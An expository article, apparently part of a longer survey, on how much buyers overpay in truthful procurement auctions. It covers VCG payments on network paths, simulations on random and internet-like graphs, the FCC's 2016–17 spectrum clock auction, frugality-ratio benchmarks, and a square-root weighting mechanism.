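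The problem is harder when sellers don't know each other's costs. Suppose A and B are now a team, each with a cost that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that two single firms could each do the job alone, one at a cost of 1 and the other at very slightly more. Dividing the team's gain is like haggling between a buyer and a seller who hide their valuations. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can make such trades happen whenever they are worthwhile without an outside subsidy. Immorlica and colleagues deduce that no auction that the sellers join willingly can always hire the cheapest team here and keep the payment within the cost of the best alternative. The result that first-price payments are low therefore applies to sellers who know each other's costs.

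When demand is uncertain, there may be no equilibrium. Immorlica and colleagues study four parallel links when the buyer may need one, two or three of them with equal probability, and the sellers must bid before they know how many. For some costs, whatever the bids, some seller can gain by undercutting a rival to win more often or by raising its bid to earn more when it wins.

A buyer can overpay even for a single contract. *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026) constructs equilibria in which the sellers randomize over very high bids. Suppose the two roofing firms, A with a cost of 70 and B with a cost of 100, always bid at least 1,000. Firm A bids more than b with probability 900/(b − 100), and firm B with probability 930/(b − 70). Any bid of 1,000 or more then gives A an expected profit of 930 and B one of 900, and any lower bid gives less. Neither firm gains by changing its bids,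 and the buyer pays at least 1,000. The same construction works with any larger number in place of 1,000. The cost difference of 30 hardly matters at such prices, so B wins nearly half the time.

Immorlica and colleagues set randomized bids aside because they want sellers to see each other's prices, but randomized bids are harder to rule out in a sealed-bid auction. If costs lie between 10 and 1,000, the winner's expected cost can approach 100 times the lowest cost when bids are unlimited, but Palazzotto and Cristi show that it is at most about 14 times the lowest cost if the buyer accepts no bid above 1,000.

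### Routes of different lengths

The lower bound for truthful auctions concerns the worst costs for each auction. Those costs may be rare, and a buyer who knows which costs are likely can aim for a low average payment. The excess is also proportional to ε, so it can vanish when the routes cost the same, and the bound depends on both routes being long. The table keeps L = 10 and ε = 10, so the rival route always costs 20. It compares the theorem's bound, with the number of overpaid owners rounded up to a whole number, with the most that VCG pays at such costs.

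| Links on the two routes | Every truthful auction can be made to pay at least | VCG can be made to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 100 and 100 | 510 | 1,010 |
| 10 and 1,000 | 110 | 10,010 |
| 1 and 100 | 20 | 1,010 |

In the last row, the theorem guarantees only a payment equal to the rival's cost, as in an auction for one contractor, while VCG pays about fifty times that much when the long route wins. Karlin and colleagues stress that the worst case for two equally long routes "in no way applies to all graphs". For a single link against a route of 100, they give a truthful auction that never pays more than 10 times the cost of the more expensive route, whereas VCG can pay up to 100 times as much as that route costs.

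## How large the overpayment is on real networks and in real auctions

Worst-case proofs use costs chosen to make an auction perform badly. Several researchers have instead computed what VCG would pay on real or simulated networks with less extreme costs. They usually measure the *average overpayment*, the sellers' total profit divided by their total cost. In Cai's example, the three owners make a profit of 21 on a total cost of 3, an average overpayment of 7, or 700 percent.

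### The internet in 2002

The internet joins thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, which carry one another's traffic. Karger and Nikolova (2004), in *VCG Overpayment in Random Graphs*, cite a 2002 calculation by Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou, Sami and Shenker of what VCG would pay these networks. Each system is a seller, and its price for a packet depends on the packet's source and destination. In a small example, a system with a cost of 1 receives 3 for a packet if the best route around it costs 2 more than the best route through it, and 9 if the best route around it costs 8 more.

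For the real internet, the four researchers started from a map of 9,107 systems and kept a group of 5,773 in which no system had a monopoly. They did not know the systems' costs, so they set each one at 1 per packet. They also assumed equal traffic between all pairs. The average price was 1.44, an overpayment of 44 percent. The price was 1 in 64 percent of cases, so the seller made no profit, and 2 in another 28 percent. The highest price was 9.

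The four researchers attributed the low overpayment to the internet's many connections, and conjectured that high prices could not last because they would tempt a rival to build a competing link. But their assumptions also help to keep the figure low. They treat all costs as equal, so any two routes with the same number of systems tie exactly, which leaves the sellers no profit. The calculation also leaves out 3,334 systems, more than a third of the map. Many of them presumably depended on a single provider, which could have charged them any price.

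### Random networks

Mihail, Papadimitriou and Saberi studied *Erdős–Rényi graphs*, networks of n points in which each pair has a direct link with the same probability p, independently of the other pairs. The sellers are the links, and each has a cost of 1. According to Karger and Nikolova, the three proved that the average overpayment stays below a fixed limit however large the network grows, and conjectured that it shrinks in proportion to 1/(np). Since np is roughly the number of links at each point, the conjecture would mean that more competition steadily lowers the overpayment.

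Karger and Nikolova disproved the conjecture. In a large enough network with p above a certain threshold, almost certainly every two points have at least two separate routes of two links between them. A pair with a direct link then has a cheapest route that costs 1 and a best alternative that costs 2, so VCG pays 2, including a profit of 1. For a pair without a direct link, two routes tie at a cost of 2, so VCG pays 2 and nobody makes a profit. A fraction p of the pairs has a direct link, so the average profit is p and the average cost is 2 − p. Therefore

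average overpayment = p/(2 − p),

which rises with p and does not depend on n. In simulations the formula began to hold when p reached about the square root of (log n)/n, or roughly 0.2 for 100 points. The table gives some of their results for networks of that size.

| Chance that two points have a direct link | Average cost of a route | Average VCG payment | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
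| 0.1 | 2.22 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 1.81 | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Up to a link density of about 0.2, extra links create short detours and the buyer pays less. Beyond that, the buyer still pays 2, and the overpayment ratio rises only because the sellers' costs fall. Karger and Nikolova suggest randomly removing links from a dense network until the ratio reaches its minimum. This would lower the ratio but save the buyer nothing, whereas the deletions Elkind studied reduce the payment.

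The number of routes therefore matters less than the gap between the best two. In the network where every pair has a direct link, each pair also has 98 detours of two links, and VCG still pays twice the cost. For a pair with no direct link and only two detours, VCG pays just the cost. Karger and Nikolova, in *Brief Announcement* (2005), explain the low figure for the internet the same way: almost every pair of systems has two routes of nearly equal cost, and the other routes hardly matter.

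### Random costs

Equal costs make such ties common. When Karger and Nikolova gave every pair of points a direct link but drew each link's cost at random between 0 and 1, the average overpayment rose from 1.46 with 10 points to 5.16 with 450. In such a large network, the cheapest route is usually a chain of very cheap links, and every link earns a profit. These figures also exaggerate the buyer's loss, because the average payment for a route fell from about 0.58 to 0.09 as the network grew, while the sellers' costs fell faster.

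The internet looks more like a *power-law graph*, in which a few hubs have many links and most points have few. Karger and Nikolova simulated such networks by adding points one at a time and linking each to two existing points, favoring those that already had many links. They removed the parts where a seller had a monopoly, which left about 80 percent of the points. When each link cost 1, the average overpayment fell from 0.49 with 100 points to 0.43 with 20,000, close to the figure for the real internet. With random costs between 0 and 1, it stayed near 0.85 for networks of 100 to 4,000 points.

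Changing the assumption about costs almost doubled the overpayment on the same kind of network, but the overpayment remained far below the worst case. Karger and Nikolova conclude that VCG payments on common real-world networks will not be much higher than true costs. Their evidence supports this for networks with many detours and independent costs. It is weaker for a network, such as a freight network, where low costs are concentrated on one route and every alternative is much longer.

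### Buying television channels

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran an *incentive auction* to move radio frequencies from television to mobile internet. In the reverse auction, the FCC bought broadcast rights from some television stations and moved the remaining stations into fewer channels. In the forward auction, it sold the cleared frequencies to mobile carriers. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, who advised the FCC on the design, explain it in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (2017).

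They use an example with three stations, N, C and S, in a row from north to south. Neighbouring stations interfere if they use the same channel, so N and S share one channel and C has another. To clear one of the two channels, the FCC can buy either C or both N and S. This is the same problem as choosing between a single link and a route of two links. If N and S would each give up broadcasting for 30 and C for 100, VCG buys N and S and pays each of them 70, a total of 140, although C would have sold for anything above 100.

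The choice exists only because of how Congress defined the stations' rights. If N and S had been entitled to keep their own channel, clearing it would have required both of them, and each would have been a monopolist. A 2012 law instead entitled each station to interference-free coverage on a channel the FCC could choose. The FCC could move a station that asked too much, so most stations lost their monopoly.

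### Why the FCC did not use VCG

One obstacle was computation. Moving 2,990 American and Canadian stations into fewer channels meant satisfying millions of restrictions on which channels pairs of stations could use. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could not find the cheapest set of stations to buy for the whole country, even with weeks on powerful computer clusters. A good approximation would not have been enough, because a VCG payment is a small difference between two very large totals. Milgrom and Segal note that with 2,000 stations, a 1 percent error in one total changes a station's payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

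Bidders also had to trust the result. Under VCG, a small local broadcaster would have had to trust an FCC calculation that it could not check, and the law required the FCC to keep the bids confidential. In a descending clock auction, a station needs to know only that its price will never rise and that it can leave whenever the price falls. Leyton-Brown and colleagues feared that small broadcasters, whose participation the auction needed, would stay away from a more confusing auction.

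The third difficulty was that the forward auction had to cover the total payment. VCG is no longer truthful if the buyer cancels the auction when payments exceed a limit. Suppose the FCC could spend at most 120 in the three-station example. With honest bids, VCG would pay 140, so the FCC would cancel and no station would earn anything. If N bids 55 instead of 30, it still receives 70, but the payment to S falls to 45. The total is then 115, so the auction goes ahead and N makes a profit of 40 by lying.

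### How the clock auction set prices

The FCC lowered a single base price round by round and offered each station the base price times its *volume*. The volume was proportional to the square root of the product of the population the station reached and the number of stations it could interfere with. Stations that were hard to place therefore got higher offers, as did those with large audiences, whose owners were likely to want more money.

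In the example, suppose C has a volume of 2 and the other stations each have a volume of 1. When the base price falls to 50, the offer to C falls to 100, and C leaves the auction to stay on the air. N and S no longer fit alongside C, so their prices freeze at 50 each and the FCC pays 100 in total, compared with 140 under VCG.

The clock auction does not always pay less than VCG. If N's cost is 60, S's is 10 and C's is 65, VCG buys C for 70. In the clock auction, N leaves when the base price reaches 60, which freezes C's price at 120, so the FCC pays 120 for the same station. If C's cost were 100, the FCC would still buy it for 120, even though N and S together cost only 70.

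In the real auction, software checked before each price cut whether the station could still fit among those staying on the air. It made about 75,000 of these checks. When the software ran out of time, the FCC assumed there was no room and froze the station's price. Freezing a price unnecessarily could cost the FCC money, but it gave no station a reason to lie. The custom-built program solved more than 96 percent of test problems within a minute, while the best commercial optimization package solved fewer than 40 percent.

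### Linking the payments to the revenue

The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels. At the end of the first reverse auction, the stations' prices added up to $86.4 billion, but the carriers offered only $23.5 billion for the resulting licences. The rules required the revenue to cover the payments to broadcasters plus about $2 billion in expenses. If revenue fell short, the FCC had to lower the number of channels and resume both auctions. With more room left for television, some frozen stations could leave the auction or face lower prices, while the carriers competed for fewer licences.

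The FCC lowered its target three times and cleared 14 channels in the fourth stage. Tom Wheeler, the outgoing chairman, put the payments to broadcasters at $10.05 billion, and the carriers paid $19.8 billion. The cost per cleared channel had fallen from about $4.1 billion to $0.7 billion. If the carriers' bids had fallen short of the cost at every target, the FCC would have bought nothing.

Starting too high raised payments, because a station that left in an early stage kept its place on the air in later ones. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, simulated the national auction and found that going through the earlier stages raised average payments by 4 to 50 percent compared with aiming for the final number of channels from the start. The size of the increase depended on the model of station values and other assumptions. They also found a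 simple alternative procedure that did nearly as well as knowing the final number in advance.

### Clock auction against VCG

No one knows what VCG would have cost nationally. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, tried to compute it for 1,399 American stations and gave up after several days. They then simulated clearing 21 channels with about 200 stations in and around New York, as far away as Boston and Washington. They drew the stations' values five times from a published statistical model and assumed that every station had a separate owner and bid its true value.

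Milgrom and Segal report that the FCC's clock auction cost 14 to 30 percent less than VCG in these simulations, and 24 percent less on average. The stations it took off the air were worth 0.8 to 10 percent more than those VCG would have bought, and 5 percent more on average. A VCG run took more than 90 days of processor time on average, and a clock auction about an hour and a half.

The saving depended on the FCC's volumes and software as well as the descending clock. Auctions with the FCC's volumes cost on average 69 percent as much as auctions that offered every station the same price. Combined with the 24 percent saving, this means that a clock auction with equal prices would have cost roughly a tenth more than VCG. A simple checker, which never moved a station once it had a channel, made the auction 1.73 times as expensive, also more than VCG. In the national simulations of *Deep Optimization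 for Spectrum Repacking* (2017), the simple checker made the auction about 3.5 times as expensive.

Volumes help only if they predict the prices stations will accept, and the evidence for that is mixed. In their later study, Newman and colleagues tested the part of the volume that depends on population. Under the older model of station values, dropping it raised average payments by 5 percent, or by 39 percent if the FCC also bought and reassigned stations in a lower frequency band. Under a new model based on bids from the actual auction, keeping it raised payments by 2 or 5 percent. Researchers who helped design the auction estimated the 24 percent saving using the older model and a single region, which is among the most crowded in the country. The estimate is good evidence that a clock auction can pay less than VCG, but weak evidence of how much the FCC saved.

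The simulations also do not show how far the $10.05 billion exceeded the broadcasters' costs. That amount is unknown because a station that wins a clock auction reveals only that its cost is no higher than the last price it accepted. Milgrom and Segal add that investors bought several stations in some markets after the design was largely complete. Such an owner could keep one station out of the auction to raise the price of the others, but the simulations assume that no owner does this.

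### Buying once and buying repeatedly

The FCC bought once, and no new television station could enter to take advantage of high prices. The conjecture that rivals will build competing links applies to buyers who return to the same market for years. Repeated buying can also hurt the buyer, because VCG requires winners to reveal their true costs, and a seller may be reluctant to do so if the same buyer or competitors could use the information next time. A clock auction protects winners from most of this risk.

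Few auctions use VCG payments, so direct evidence is scarce. One case comes from an auction run by a seller, where the corresponding problem is too little revenue. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) describes a VCG rule adopted by the FCC under which some winners paid nothing for certain packages, although losers had bid competitively.

Many electricity markets pay all suppliers the price of the most expensive accepted offer, a rule called *pay-as-clear*. *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* (2025) proves that VCG can be more expensive. In one constructed market with n suppliers, VCG's price per unit exceeds the price in the worst pay-as-clear equilibrium by a factor that grows like log n. This is another worst case, though milder than the one for paths, and it doesn't show what VCG would cost with the bids that real power plants submit.

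## The frugality ratio: what a payment should be compared with

In Cai's example, VCG pays 24 for a route that costs 3 when the rival route costs 10. The payment is eight times the winners' cost but only 2.4 times the rival's. To compare auctions on any job, not only a choice between two routes, we need a rule for choosing what to divide the payment by.

Comparing payments with the cost of the cheapest feasible set does not separate good auctions from bad ones, because the ratio can be arbitrarily large in every truthful auction that always hires someone. Suppose two firms can each do a job at a cost of 1, and a truthful auction hires firm A. If A's cost falls to 0.001 while B's stays at 1, the auction still hires A, because a winner who lowers its bid still wins. A's threshold payment is at least 1, because A also won with a bid of 1. The buyer therefore pays at least 1,000 times the lowest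 cost, and the ratio grows without limit as A's cost approaches zero. For a single contract, Karlin and colleagues treat the second-lowest cost, the amount Vickrey's auction pays, as the natural baseline.

### The cheapest separate rival

Archer and Tardos extended this baseline to teams in *Frugal path mechanisms*. They divided the payment by the cost of the cheapest route that shares no link with the winning one. Their *frugality ratio* is the largest value of this fraction over all possible costs. If a route of ten free links competes with a single link that costs 1, VCG pays 10 and the fraction is 10. With k links on the winning route, the fraction cannot exceed k, because VCG pays no owner more than the rival route costs.

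Talwar's *The Price of Truth* (2003) applied the measure to other jobs to find out on which of them VCG overpays. For spanning trees the ratio is 1, meaning that VCG never pays more than the cost of the cheapest separate tree, as Cai's slides prove. Talwar also studied set covers, where each seller can do some of the buyer's tasks and the buyer must hire sellers who together can do them all.

A *vertex cover* is the special case in which exactly two sellers can do each task. For example, the sellers may be guards stationed at the junctions of a building, where the buyer needs a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. Talwar proved that VCG's ratio here is at most Δ, the largest number of corridors that meet at one junction. If a hired guard asks for more than the combined cost of the unhired guards at neighbouring junctions, the buyer can hire those guards instead, so no guard receives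 more than that sum. Each unhired guard has at most Δ neighbours and so counts towards at most Δ payments. The total payment is therefore at most Δ times the cost of all the unhired guards, who form the separate rival team if one exists. A hub with ten corridors reaches this bound. If the guards at the ten outer ends are free and the guard at the hub costs 1, VCG hires the ten and pays each of them 1, for a total of ten times the hub guard's cost.

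### Jobs without a separate rival

Suppose the cheapest route from s to t consists of three free one-way links, e₁, e₂ and e₃. Two other links cost 1 each, one bypassing e₁ and e₂ and the other bypassing e₂ and e₃. No seller has a monopoly, because if any one of the free links drops out, the buyer can still get from s to t at a cost of 1. VCG therefore pays each of the three owners 1, or 3 in all. But the first bypass needs e₃ and the second needs e₁, so no route avoids all three free links, and there is no separate route whose cost can be compared with the payment of 3.

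Adding a separate rival does not fix the measure. If someone builds a direct link from s to t that costs 1,000, VCG still pays 3, because nobody would use the new link. The payment is now 0.003 times the rival's cost, which makes VCG look very cheap.

The gap affects many jobs. A spanning tree on a ring of links uses all of them but one, so two trees on the same ring nearly always share links. For vertex covers, Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2007) point out in *Frugality Ratios And Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Vertex Cover* that two teams can have no guard in common only if the junctions fall into two groups and every corridor runs from one group to the other. In a triangle of corridors, any adequate team includes at least two of the three guards, so any two teams share a guard.

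### A benchmark from the first-price auction

Karlin and colleagues replaced the rival's cost with an estimate of what the buyer would pay in a first-price auction, where the winners raise their bids until any higher bid would lose to a rival. The frugality ratio then measures how much more the buyer pays to get honest bids.

Let S be the cheapest feasible set at the true costs. Write b_e for the bid of seller e, b(X) and c(X) for the total bids and costs of a group X, and S∖T for the members of S who are not in T. The benchmark ν(c) is the smallest total b(S) that meets three conditions:

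1. b_e ≥ c_e for every seller e.
2. b(S∖T) ≤ c(T∖S) for every feasible set T.
3. For every e in S there is a feasible set T_e that does not contain e and for which b(S∖T_e) = c(T_e∖S).

The first condition means that no seller agrees to a loss. The second means that S is still a cheapest choice when the losers bid their costs, because the winners that any rival set would replace bid no more in total than their replacements cost. The third means that each winner has bid as high as it can, because some set without that winner is exactly as cheap and would be chosen if the winner asked for more.

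In Cai's example, the only competing route is the link that costs 10, so the three winning bids must add up to 10, and ν(c) = 10. VCG pays 2.4 times this benchmark. When the routes share no links, ν(c) equals the cost of the second-cheapest route, so the new measure is the same as the old one.

On the network with two bypasses, condition 2 gives b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1 and b₂ + b₃ ≤ 1. Only the first inequality limits e₁'s bid and only the second limits e₃'s, so condition 3 makes both equalities. The bids then total 2 − b₂, which is smallest when e₂ bids 1 and the other two links bid 0. This gives ν(c) = 1, a third of what VCG pays.

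Suppose a buyer needs a spanning tree in a ring of n points and n links, where one link costs 1 and the rest are free. The n − 1 free links win. The spare link can replace any one of them but not two at once, so each winner has its own limit, b_e ≤ 1, and bids 1. Here ν(c) = n − 1, which is exactly what VCG pays. Although the whole ring costs only 1, VCG does not overpay by this measure, because a first-price auction would be just as expensive. VCG overpays on a path because its payments do not account for the limit that a rival's cost sets on the winners' combined bids, and the ring has no such combined limit.

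With the benchmark in place, the frugality ratio of a truthful mechanism that pays p(c) at costs c is

φ = the largest value of p(c)/ν(c) over all costs c.

For VCG, this ratio lies between 1 and the number of winners. The lower limit follows from condition 2. Let T be the cheapest feasible set without some winner e. The members of S∖T may bid at most c(T∖S) in total, and those other than e bid at least their costs, so e can bid at most c_e + c(T) − c(S). This is e's VCG payment, so VCG never pays less than ν(c) in total. McCabe (2012) proves the upper limit from condition 3 in *Frugality in Set-System Auctions*. The set T_e satisfies b(S∖T_e) = c(T_e∖S), and the sellers who belong to both S and T_e bid at least their costs. Adding them to both sides gives b(S) ≥ c(T_e), so the benchmark is at least the cost of the cheapest feasible set without e. Since e's VCG payment never exceeds that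 cost, each winner receives at most ν(c), and the ratio is at most the number of winners. With n sellers and no monopolist, there are at most n − 1 winners.

A high ratio may come from the mechanism or from the job. Karlin and colleagues therefore define a ratio for the job itself, the lowest that any truthful mechanism can achieve on it. Kempe, Salek and Moore, in *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers Flows and Cuts*, credit Talwar with the name "price of truth" for this kind of quantity. A mechanism is *competitive* for a family of jobs if its ratio is within a constant factor of the lowest possible one on every job in the family. A ratio of 50 can be close to the lowest possible on a network of two long routes, but poor on a network where another truthful mechanism achieves 5.

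### When VCG pays exactly the benchmark

The ring belongs to a large class of jobs on which VCG has a frugality ratio of 1. In these jobs, sellers can be exchanged one for one. For any two feasible sets S and T with no superfluous members, each seller in S∖T can be paired with a different seller in T∖S, with nobody left unpaired, so that replacing any one seller in S with its partner leaves S feasible. Mathematicians call such sets the *bases of a matroid*.

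Spanning trees are the standard example, since when a tree loses a link, another single link can always reconnect it. Another example is a buyer who needs any five units of a product from sellers who have one unit each. Routes fail the test because if a route of three links competes with a single link, the sellers cannot even be paired one to one.

Karlin and colleagues prove that VCG has a frugality ratio of 1 if and only if the feasible sets are the bases of a monopoly-free matroid. To see that such bases give a ratio of 1, take bids that meet the three conditions, a winner e, and its set T_e. Pair the sellers of S∖T_e with those of T_e∖S so that swapping any one pair gives a feasible set. By condition 2, each winner in S∖T_e then bids at most its partner's cost. Adding these limits gives b(S∖T_e) ≤ c(T_e∖S). Condition 3 makes the two sides equal, so each of these winners, including e,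 bids exactly its partner's cost. VCG cannot pay e more than that, because the buyer could take the partner instead. It also cannot pay less than e's bid, so it pays exactly that bid.

For the other direction, suppose two feasible sets S and T have no such pairing. The proof has two cases, each with costs that make VCG overpay.

- If S is larger than T, let every member of S be free, let each member of T∖S cost 1, and make everyone else prohibitively expensive. Condition 2 limits the winners in S∖T to a combined total equal to the number of sellers in T∖S. VCG pays each of them at least 1, and there are more of them. Three free links against one link that costs 1 is the simplest instance.
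- If the sets are equally large, a classical result on pairings, Hall's theorem, says that some group of winners in S∖T has too few possible substitutes in T∖S. Let those substitutes cost 2 each and the other members of T∖S cost 1. Replacing a winner from the group takes either one seller who costs 2 or at least two sellers, so VCG pays each member of the group at least 2 and every other winner in S∖T at least 1. The benchmark allows them only the total cost of T∖S, which is less because the substitutes are fewer than the group.

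Sellers who belong to both S and T do not rescue VCG in either case, because it pays them at least their benchmark bids.

In the second case, there are two separate routes of two links each. Each link costs 0 on the first route and 1 on the second. If any link of the first route were unavailable, the buyer would need the whole second route, which costs 2. VCG therefore pays each winner 2, or 4 in all, while ν(c) = 2.

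Under the older measure, VCG has a ratio of 1 on a larger class of jobs, which Talwar named *frugoids*. Every matroid with a separate rival is a frugoid, but some frugoids are not matroids. On those, VCG never pays more than the separate rival costs, but for some costs c it pays more than ν(c). Comparing payments with ν(c) therefore shows overpayments that the older measure does not.

### Is ν(c) the price of a real auction?

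The three conditions only loosely describe a Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction, which may have no exact equilibrium because of ties. Karlin and colleagues note that even when equilibria exist, the one with the lowest payment may select a set other than S. They suggest assuming that sellers ignore gains below some threshold and letting that threshold shrink to zero, or letting the auctioneer break ties by looking at the true costs. But they prefer to define ν(c) directly by the three conditions, so that it exists for every monopoly-free job. They add that the intuition behind ν(c), that no auction can be expected to pay less, still needs a more rigorous argument.

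Elkind and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria are exactly the bids that meet the three conditions. The buyer knows all the costs and selects S, and the members of S then name their prices. If these prices make some other set cheaper, the buyer rejects them and fines every member who asked for more than its cost. Each member therefore asks for as much as it can without making another set cheaper, since asking for less gives up money and asking for more brings the fine.

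The sellers in this game know one another's costs, as they must for first-price payments to be low. Some of the gap between VCG's payment and ν(c) therefore comes from dealing with sellers who lack this knowledge.

### The cheapest equilibrium or the dearest

When several sets of bids meet the conditions, ν(c) is the lowest total, which is best for the buyer. Elkind and colleagues question this choice. It is reasonable if the buyer makes the offers and the sellers can only accept or refuse, but sellers who name their prices may settle on the highest total that the conditions allow. If sellers can also pay each other, one winner might bid below its cost so that others can bid more and share the proceeds with it, so condition 1 weakens to b_e ≥ 0. Taking the lowest or highest total, with or without payments between sellers, gives four benchmarks.

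The four benchmarks all differ on the network with two bypasses if e₁ and e₃ cost 2, e₂ costs 1 and each bypass costs 5. As before, both limits are equalities, b₁ + b₂ = 5 and b₂ + b₃ = 5, so the total is 10 − b₂. The total falls as b₂ rises because b₂ counts toward both limits, and the benchmarks differ only in the value of b₂.

| Benchmark | Bids of e₁, e₂, e₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total, winners can pay each other | 0, 5, 0 | 5 |
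| Lowest total, every winner covers its cost: ν(c) | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |
| Highest total, every winner covers its cost: µ(c) | 4, 1, 4 | 9 |
| Highest total, winners can pay each other | 5, 0, 5 | 10 |

The route costs 5 and VCG pays 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. The four totals always come in this order, for any job and any costs.

Elkind and colleagues regard the two extreme benchmarks as unsuitable in most settings. The lowest can fall below the winners' costs. If e₁, e₃ and both bypasses cost 1 and e₂ is free, the bids 0, 1 and 0 qualify and total 1, although the route costs 2. The highest can exceed what VCG pays. If instead e₂ and the bypasses cost 1 and e₁ and e₃ are free, the bids 1, 0 and 1 qualify and total 2, while VCG pays 1, which gives it a frugality ratio of 1/2. Elkind and colleagues suggest reserving the highest benchmark for auctions meant to withstand sellers who collude and share their gains.

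That leaves ν(c) and µ(c), neither of which exceeds the VCG payment. In the original example, where all three links are free and each bypass costs 1, ν(c) is 1, µ(c) is 2, and VCG pays 3.

One argument for µ(c) is that, unlike ν(c), it can never rise when competition increases, because a new rival set only adds another limit on the bids. Suppose a second free link appears alongside e₂ in the original example. Then e₂ must bid 0, so e₁ and e₃ bid 1 each and ν(c) rises from 1 to 2. VCG's payment falls from 3 to 2, so it goes from three times ν(c) to exactly ν(c), partly because ν(c) itself rose. For general jobs, a single additional feasible set can multiply ν(c) by one less than the number of winners.

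The other argument is that µ(c) is easier to compute. Finding ν(c) is NP-hard, even for paths, a result that Elkind and colleagues credit to Chen and Karlin. The difficulty comes from condition 3, because for each winner one has to choose which rival set holds it back. The definition of µ(c) doesn't need this condition, since bids with the highest total leave no winner room to ask for more. Without it, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, and for paths a shortest-path algorithm can check the limits. The buyer doesn't need to compute a benchmark to run an auction, but proving that a mechanism is frugal requires showing that the benchmark is not too small. Karlin and colleagues name their poor understanding of ν(c) as the main obstacle to extending their results to other jobs.

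McCabe observes that work on frugality has moved from ν(c) towards µ(c). The argument for keeping ν(c) is that µ(c), which is at least as large, is an easier benchmark to meet. A mechanism whose payment stays within some multiple of ν(c) also stays within that multiple of µ(c), but the reverse need not hold. Elkind and colleagues therefore call ν(c) the most demanding of the realistic benchmarks, and they use it in their main result about vertex covers.

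### What the choice changes

For a single path, µ(c) is at most twice ν(c). As before, c(1) is the cost of the cheapest route and c(2) the cost of the cheapest pair of routes that share no link. Karlin and colleagues prove that ν(c) is at least half of c(2) and state that no equilibrium costs more than c(2) − c(1). Gravin (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Design of Reverse Auctions*, shows that µ(c) is at least this large, so µ(c) equals c(2) − c(1). This is at most c(2), which gives the bound. In the example with the table, the two routes that use a bypass cost 7 each and share no link, so ν(c) is at least 14/2 = 7 and µ(c) is 14 − 5 = 9. Both match the totals in the table.

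Other jobs allow a much wider gap. In McCabe's example, a buyer wants three lambs. Three smallholders would each give up one lamb for nothing, and a farmer sells a pair for 40. The farmer can replace any two of the smallholders, so no two of them can ask for more than 40 together. If one asks for 40 and the others for nothing, the total is 40, which is ν(c). If each asks for 20, the total is 60, which is µ(c). VCG pays each smallholder 40, or 120 in all.

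Elkind and colleagues widen this gap with a vertex cover example that amounts to the following. A team has eleven members who each cost nothing, and one of them is a coordinator. An outsider who costs 1 can replace the coordinator together with any one of the other ten, and no other replacement is possible. If the coordinator asks for 1, nobody else can ask for anything, so ν(c) = 1. If the coordinator asks for nothing, each of the others can ask for 1, so µ(c) = 10. VCG pays 11, which is eleven times ν(c) but only a tenth more than µ(c). In general the two benchmarks can differ by a factor close to the number of sellers, whereas for matroids all four benchmarks coincide.

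At any given costs, the auction that pays less has the lower ratio under either benchmark. But the frugality ratio is the ratio at the worst costs, and the benchmark affects which costs are worst. Suppose an auction on the network with two bypasses pays 3 when all three links are free and 1 when the middle link costs 1, as VCG does, and a hypothetical second auction pays 2 in both cases. The benchmark ν(c) is 1 in both cases, so the worst ratios over these two cases are 3 for the first auction and 2 for the second, and the second ranks higher. The benchmark µ(c) is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the worst ratios are 1.5 and 2, and the first auction ranks higher.

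The choice of benchmark also affects whether a mechanism counts as the best possible. Gravin studies a buyer who needs k routes that share no links. One mechanism for this problem achieves the lowest ratio to µ(c) of any truthful mechanism, apart from those too irregular to run in practice. When the benchmark is ν(c), Gravin can prove only that the mechanism is within a factor of k + 1 of the best. Kempe, Salek and Moore arrived at the same mechanism independently and measured it only against µ(c).

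## Paying less by weighting the bids

Under VCG, the buyer pays each owner on the winning route their bid plus the full amount by which the route beat its rival. For a given lead, the overpayment therefore grows with the number of owners, but VCG ignores that number and picks the route with the lower total bid. Karlin and colleagues proposed multiplying each route's total bid by a factor that grows with its number of owners and hiring the route with the lower result. This can save the buyer a lot when the routes have different numbers of owners, but it changes nothing when the numbers are equal.

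### Two routes of different lengths

Let P₁ have s₁ links and P₂ have s₂, with no link in common. The *square-root mechanism* buys P₁ if

√s₁ · c(P₁) ≤ √s₂ · c(P₂)

and buys P₂ otherwise. This rule is monotone, so threshold payments make it truthful.

If P₁ wins, any one of its owners could raise its bid until the route's total reached √(s₂/s₁) · c(P₂). Each owner therefore receives its own cost plus √(s₂/s₁) · c(P₂) − c(P₁). Over the s₁ owners this adds up to

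total payment = √(s₁s₂) · c(P₂) − (s₁ − 1) · c(P₁).

The benchmark ν(c) is the cost of the more expensive route, which is at least c(P₂), so the buyer pays at most √(s₁s₂) times the benchmark. The same bound holds with the routes exchanged. VCG's ratio on this network is the larger of s₁ and s₂.

A buyer can choose between a route of 100 links, each with a different owner, and a single link. If the 100 links cost nothing and the single link costs 1, the buyer pays 100 under VCG. The square-root mechanism multiplies the long route's total by 10, so each owner can ask for only 0.1 and the buyer pays 10. If the single link costs nothing and the long route costs 1 in total, the buyer pays 1 under VCG. Under the square-root mechanism the buyer pays 10, because the single link's owner could ask for that much before losing to the long route.

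Any handicap involves this trade-off. If the buyer multiplies the long route's total by h, it pays 100/h in the first case and h in the second. The product of the two payments is 100 for every h, so the larger one is smallest when h is 10 and both payments are 10.

The table shows payments between these extremes. The long route always costs 1 in all.

| Cost of the single link | VCG pays | Square-root mechanism pays |
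|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 101 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,901 | 101 |

VCG is cheaper for the buyer only while the single link costs less than 1.09. Above that, the handicap saves money, and the savings soon become large.

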